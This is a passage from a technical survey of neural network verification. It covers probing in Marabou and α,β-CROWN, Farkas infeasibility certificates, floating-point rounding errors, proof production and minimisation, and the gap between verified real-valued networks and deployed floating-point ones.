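During the search, a propositional logic solver combines the implications. If ReLU 1 being on forces ReLU 2 on, and ReLU 2 being on forces ReLU 3 off, the verifier can reject any subproblem where ReLUs 1 and 3 are both on, without computing any bounds. The verifier also uses the implications to shorten the cuts it learns, because a cut that mentions fewer ReLUs excludes more subproblems.

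A probe has to be fast, because each unstable ReLU needs two probes. In α,β-CROWN, a probe is one pass of bound propagation that reuses slopes from the initial bounds. In Marabou, it is one DeepPoly pass followed by a simplex check for contradictions that runs for at most 400 steps. So even in Marabou, which is built on the simplex method, Davis and Wu avoid solving a complete linear program.

The next table compares each verifier with and without the probing and the steps that build on it. The versions without the probing already learn cuts from the search.

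| Verifier | Benchmark | Proved infeasible, without | Proved infeasible, with | Timed out, without | Timed out, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 40 | 15 |
| Marabou | MNIST | 102 | 137 | 122 | 85 |
| Marabou | Language networks | 242 | 266 | 238 | 235 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 9 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 18 | 16 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 35 | 33 |
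| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 26 | 22 |

Marabou gained far more from probing than α,β-CROWN did. This doesn't show that probing suits Marabou better, because the benchmarks differ and α,β-CROWN had fewer open queries left to solve. On the language networks, Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples with probing than without. Davis and Wu attribute this to chance, because probing changes the order in which the search visits subproblems.

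Probing took 19% of Marabou's running time on the MNIST queries and at most 6% on every other benchmark. On CNN-B-Adv, probing cut the average number of subproblems from 9,096 to 2,652, yet α,β-CROWN proved only two more queries infeasible.

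## Can an infeasibility verdict from a linear program be trusted?

An infeasibility verdict from a linear program can usually be trusted, but it is not a proof on its own. The argument that LP tightening never excludes a real input assumes exact arithmetic, and LP solvers round their numbers. Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by running the supposed counterexample through the network, but an "infeasible" answer comes with no input to run. The user instead needs evidence in the form of a list of multipliers that combines the constraints into a contradiction. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, made Marabou output such evidence for 113 infeasible ACAS Xu queries. A separate checker fully confirmed 97 of them, and a more precise solver confirmed the steps that had failed in the other 16.

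### How rounding can make a bound wrong

A floating-point number has a fixed number of binary digits, and most decimals, even 0.1, do not fit exactly. Nearly every operation therefore rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the answer. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), give the example of (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, which differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) on a computer.

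LP solvers also use tolerances, often around 10⁻⁶. They accept a point that violates a constraint by less than the tolerance, and they stop when further improvement looks negligible. Accepting extra points is mostly harmless because it can only raise a maximum, but stopping early is more dangerous because the reported maximum may be too low to be a valid upper bound.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation value can reach 10⁻⁷, but the solver reports a maximum of −10⁻⁹. The verifier then treats the ReLU as always off. Every later linear program excludes the inputs that turn it on, so the layer-by-layer proof of validity fails from that point. If each of the next five layers magnifies an error of 10⁻⁷ tenfold, it grows to 0.01, which matters if the property holds by a margin of only 0.001.

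The constraints themselves can also be wrong. For a ReLU neuron whose input lies between −1 and 2, the triangle relaxation's upper constraint is y ≤ ⅔(x + 1). If the verifier rounds the slope down to 0.666, the constraint allows at most 1.998 at x = 2, where the real ReLU outputs 2. Using exact arithmetic in the solver would not correct this error.

### Farkas' lemma

Write the constraints of a linear program as Av ≤ b, where v lists all the variables. By Farkas' lemma, exactly one of these statements is true:

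- Some v satisfies every constraint.
- There are multipliers λ, none of them negative, with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Such multipliers rule out a solution. If some v satisfied Av ≤ b, multiplying each constraint by its λ and adding them up would give 0 ≤ λᵀb, but λᵀb is negative. The harder part of the lemma to prove is that every infeasible system has such multipliers.

In an earlier example, the condition that h₁ and h₂ both be at least 1.6 reduced to x₁ + 2 ≥ 3.2 with x₁ ≤ 1. In the lemma's form, these constraints are −x₁ ≤ −1.2 and x₁ ≤ 1. Multiplying both by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.2, which is false.

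The same proof works on the original constraints, without simplifying them first:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| h₁ − a₁/2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| h₂ − a₂/2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| a₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0 | ½ |
| a₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0 | ½ |
| −h₁ ≤ −1.6 | 1 |
| −h₂ ≤ −1.6 | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 1 |

All the variables cancel, and the right-hand sides add up to −0.2. (The multiplier of an equation may also be negative.)

A program can check this proof using only multiplication and addition, which can be done in exact fractions, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, shows that the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

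### Repairing inexact multipliers

Multipliers from a floating-point solver are rarely exact, so the variables may not cancel completely. Suppose the solver returns 1 and 0.99 for the two constraints on x₁. Their weighted sum is −0.01x₁ ≤ −0.21, which is not a contradiction by itself. But x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so the left side is at least −0.01 and the inequality cannot hold, which still proves infeasibility.

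Isac and colleagues use a version of the lemma in which the constraints are equations, AV = 0, with a lower and an upper bound on each variable. Any multipliers w give a valid equation, wᵀAV = 0. The checker computes the largest value the left side can take within the variables' bounds. If this value is negative, the equation has no solution within those bounds, whether or not any variables cancel.

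The same idea turns any approximate dual solution into a safe bound, as Neumaier and Shcherbina showed for linear programs in 2004. To bound c·v from above, subject to Av ≤ b and l ≤ v ≤ u, take the solver's multipliers and replace any negative ones with 0. Then compute what is left over, r = c − Aᵀλ. For every feasible v,

c·v ≤ λᵀb + Σⱼ max(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ).

If the dual multipliers are exact, r is zero and so is the sum. Small errors in the multipliers add a small sum, which leaves the bound valid but a little looser than the optimum. The correction requires finite bounds on every variable, which a verifier already has from interval propagation.

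Correcting a bound for solver error can prevent the verifier from proving that a ReLU is stable. In the worked example, adding the upper lines for h₁ and h₂ proved that b₁ ≤ 0. If the solver returns a multiplier of 0.999 instead of 1 for the first line, the corrected bound is b₁ ≤ 0.001, and the verifier must treat the ReLU as unstable. The true maximum of b₁ is −1, so a tighter relaxation would have left more room for such errors.

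The correction is also subject to rounding error. *Directed rounding* handles this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Interval propagation can use it at every step, so rounding widens the intervals but never excludes a true value.

Directed rounding can be slow. Tsao and Talbot report that PyRAT, one of the few verifiers to use it, spends a lot of time switching the processor between rounding modes. On GPUs, PyRAT uses the PyTorch library, which does not let it control rounding, so its guarantee holds only on CPUs.

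### Wrong verdicts in practice

Tsao and Talbot tested four verifiers and their own solver, JET, on nine queries from a benchmark of the 2025 verification competition. JET combines directed rounding with a search that repeatedly halves the input box. They switched off the attacks that some verifiers first run to find counterexamples, and allowed five minutes per query.

Some verifiers answered "infeasible" on two queries that have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN got both wrong when it ran on a CPU and one wrong when it ran on a GPU. PyRAT got both wrong on a GPU. Marabou, JET and NeuralSAT found counterexamples to both, but JET timed out on the other seven queries.

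These failures provide little evidence about linear programs, because α,β-CROWN and PyRAT get their bounds without an LP solver. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding but do not trace each one to its cause. In the competition, with attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN answered every query in this benchmark correctly. An attack can prevent a false proof by finding the counterexample first, but gives no protection when the counterexample is hard to find.

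Their separate test of Gurobi is also only indirect evidence. They gave it six equations containing sines and cosines, and three of the six values in its solution fell outside the intervals that a rigorous solver had computed. Those three values missed by only about 10⁻¹⁴, and the problem was not a linear program.

Someone could also look for such errors deliberately. An early reference on this is Jia and Rinard's 2021 paper on exploiting verified networks through floating-point error.

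Other failures come from software bugs rather than rounding. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), which introduces the VeriStress-GT benchmark, reports a bug in an open-source verifier. It affected the step that simplifies a MILP before solving it, for queries whose unsafe conditions are joined by "or". Such a query is infeasible only if every alternative is infeasible. The bug appeared only under a specific combination of circumstances. The benchmark could expose it because the correct answers do not depend on any verifier. Researchers who instead rely on the majority answer among verifiers may miss an error or mistake it for an ordinary disagreement.

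### Proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues record Marabou's search as a tree. Each inner node stores a split, and each leaf stores the multipliers for one contradiction.

Their example is a tiny network with s = x₁ − x₂, p = max(s, 0), t = −2p and y = max(t, 0). The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof has three leaves:

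- If the first ReLU is off, s must be at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.
- If the first is on and the second off, y is 0, but the query requires at least 0.25.
- If both are on, t must be at least 0, but t = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −2.

The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction. It uses no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

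Marabou also tightens bounds thousands of times during a search, and a separate proof of each new bound would use too much memory. Marabou therefore keeps two lists of multipliers per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. It updates the lists so that they always derive the current bounds directly from the subproblem's starting bounds. Some deductions use a ReLU instead of an equation. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. The proof stores these deductions as lemmas, and the checker accepts only lemmas that follow a rule on a fixed list.

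The test covered 180 queries, four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The 113 infeasible queries produced over 1.46 million leaves, and 77 of those leaves failed the check. Isac and colleagues passed these 77 to cvc5, a solver that generally uses sound arithmetic. It proved every one infeasible in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions about these leaves were right despite its incorrect multipliers. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

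### Making the proofs smaller

Memory is a bigger obstacle than time. Marabou stores lemmas as it finds them, although many play no part in the final contradiction. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove the unnecessary ones in two steps:

1. Start from the contradiction at a leaf and trace which bounds it uses, then which earlier lemmas those bounds use, and so on. Delete the lemmas that this never reaches.
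2. Use any slack in the contradiction. If the checker's sum is −2 and going back to a variable's original, looser bound would raise it only to −1, the sum is still negative. The proof no longer needs the lemma that tightened that bound.

The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by about 30% to 88%. It increased verification time by 7% to 20% on most benchmarks. The table shows four of the six benchmarks. Proof size is the average number of multiplier lists, and the averages include only queries that every version solved.

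| Benchmark | Proof size, before | Proof size, after | Checking (s), before | Checking (s), after | Proved infeasible, before | Proved infeasible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 | 8 | 82 | 96 |
| MNIST, 7 layers of 250 | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 | 365 | 107 | 119 |
| Language networks | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 196 | 215 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 163 | 160 |

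On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 queries. Using only the first step eliminated these failures and raised the number of queries proved infeasible to 107, more than using both steps did. On the MNIST network, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them.

One ACAS Xu query still either failed the check or ran out of memory. Isac and colleagues suspect, as they did in 2022, that Marabou is numerically unstable on it. The networks are also small, and the largest in the table has 1,750 ReLUs. The researchers included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version could reasonably handle.

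### Bounds that the proofs leave out

Marabou's proofs do not cover most of the tightening that happens before search. In the 2022 version, preprocessing runs before proof production starts, so the proof relies on the preprocessed bounds without justification. If one of those bounds is wrong, the verdict can be false even when every later step passes the proof check.

During the search, that version records interval tightening on individual equations and uses of the ReLU rules on the checker's list. Isac and colleagues switched off the other bound-tightening methods for their experiments, so the proofs cover neither a separate LP tightening pass nor symbolic bound propagation. In 2025, they still listed proofs for abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes DeepPoly, as future work. Abstract interpretation is harder to support because the checker must also confirm that each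 linear relaxation contains the activation function. Users currently have to choose between checkable proofs and some of the methods that make Marabou fast.

Every LP bound has dual multipliers that prove it, and Gokavarapu proposes storing them whenever the verifier tightens a neuron's bounds. To prove g·v ≤ β, the multipliers must satisfy λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β. Such bounds can also certify that a ReLU is stable. If the relaxed query becomes infeasible, the solver outputs Farkas multipliers.

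Such a proof would be fairly short for a query settled before search, with at most two certified bounds per neuron and no tree of cases. The checker would work through the layers from front to back, in the same order as the tightening.

But Gokavarapu presents the method only through proofs, pseudocode and a worked example with two ReLUs, without software or benchmark results. The method also requires λᵀA = gᵀ to hold exactly, which floating-point multipliers usually don't satisfy. The safe-bound correction could account for the error, though it would loosen the bounds slightly.

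### The network on paper and the network in use

Even an exact proof applies to an idealised network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because representable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart and 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. Reordered as (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1, the same sum gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order can prove, even with directed rounding, that the value is exactly 1, while a deployed network that uses the first order outputs 0.

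In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit such differences. The networks detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Because the networks were designed to do this, the result does not show how often an ordinary trained network would do so. Szász and colleagues also argue that guarantees for the deployed network require significantly more computation.

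*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a new version of the file format for properties, makes the assumption explicit. A query can declare its numbers to be of type "real", which allows the verifier to treat the network as a function over real numbers. Without that declaration, the verdict must hold for the floating-point types in the network file.
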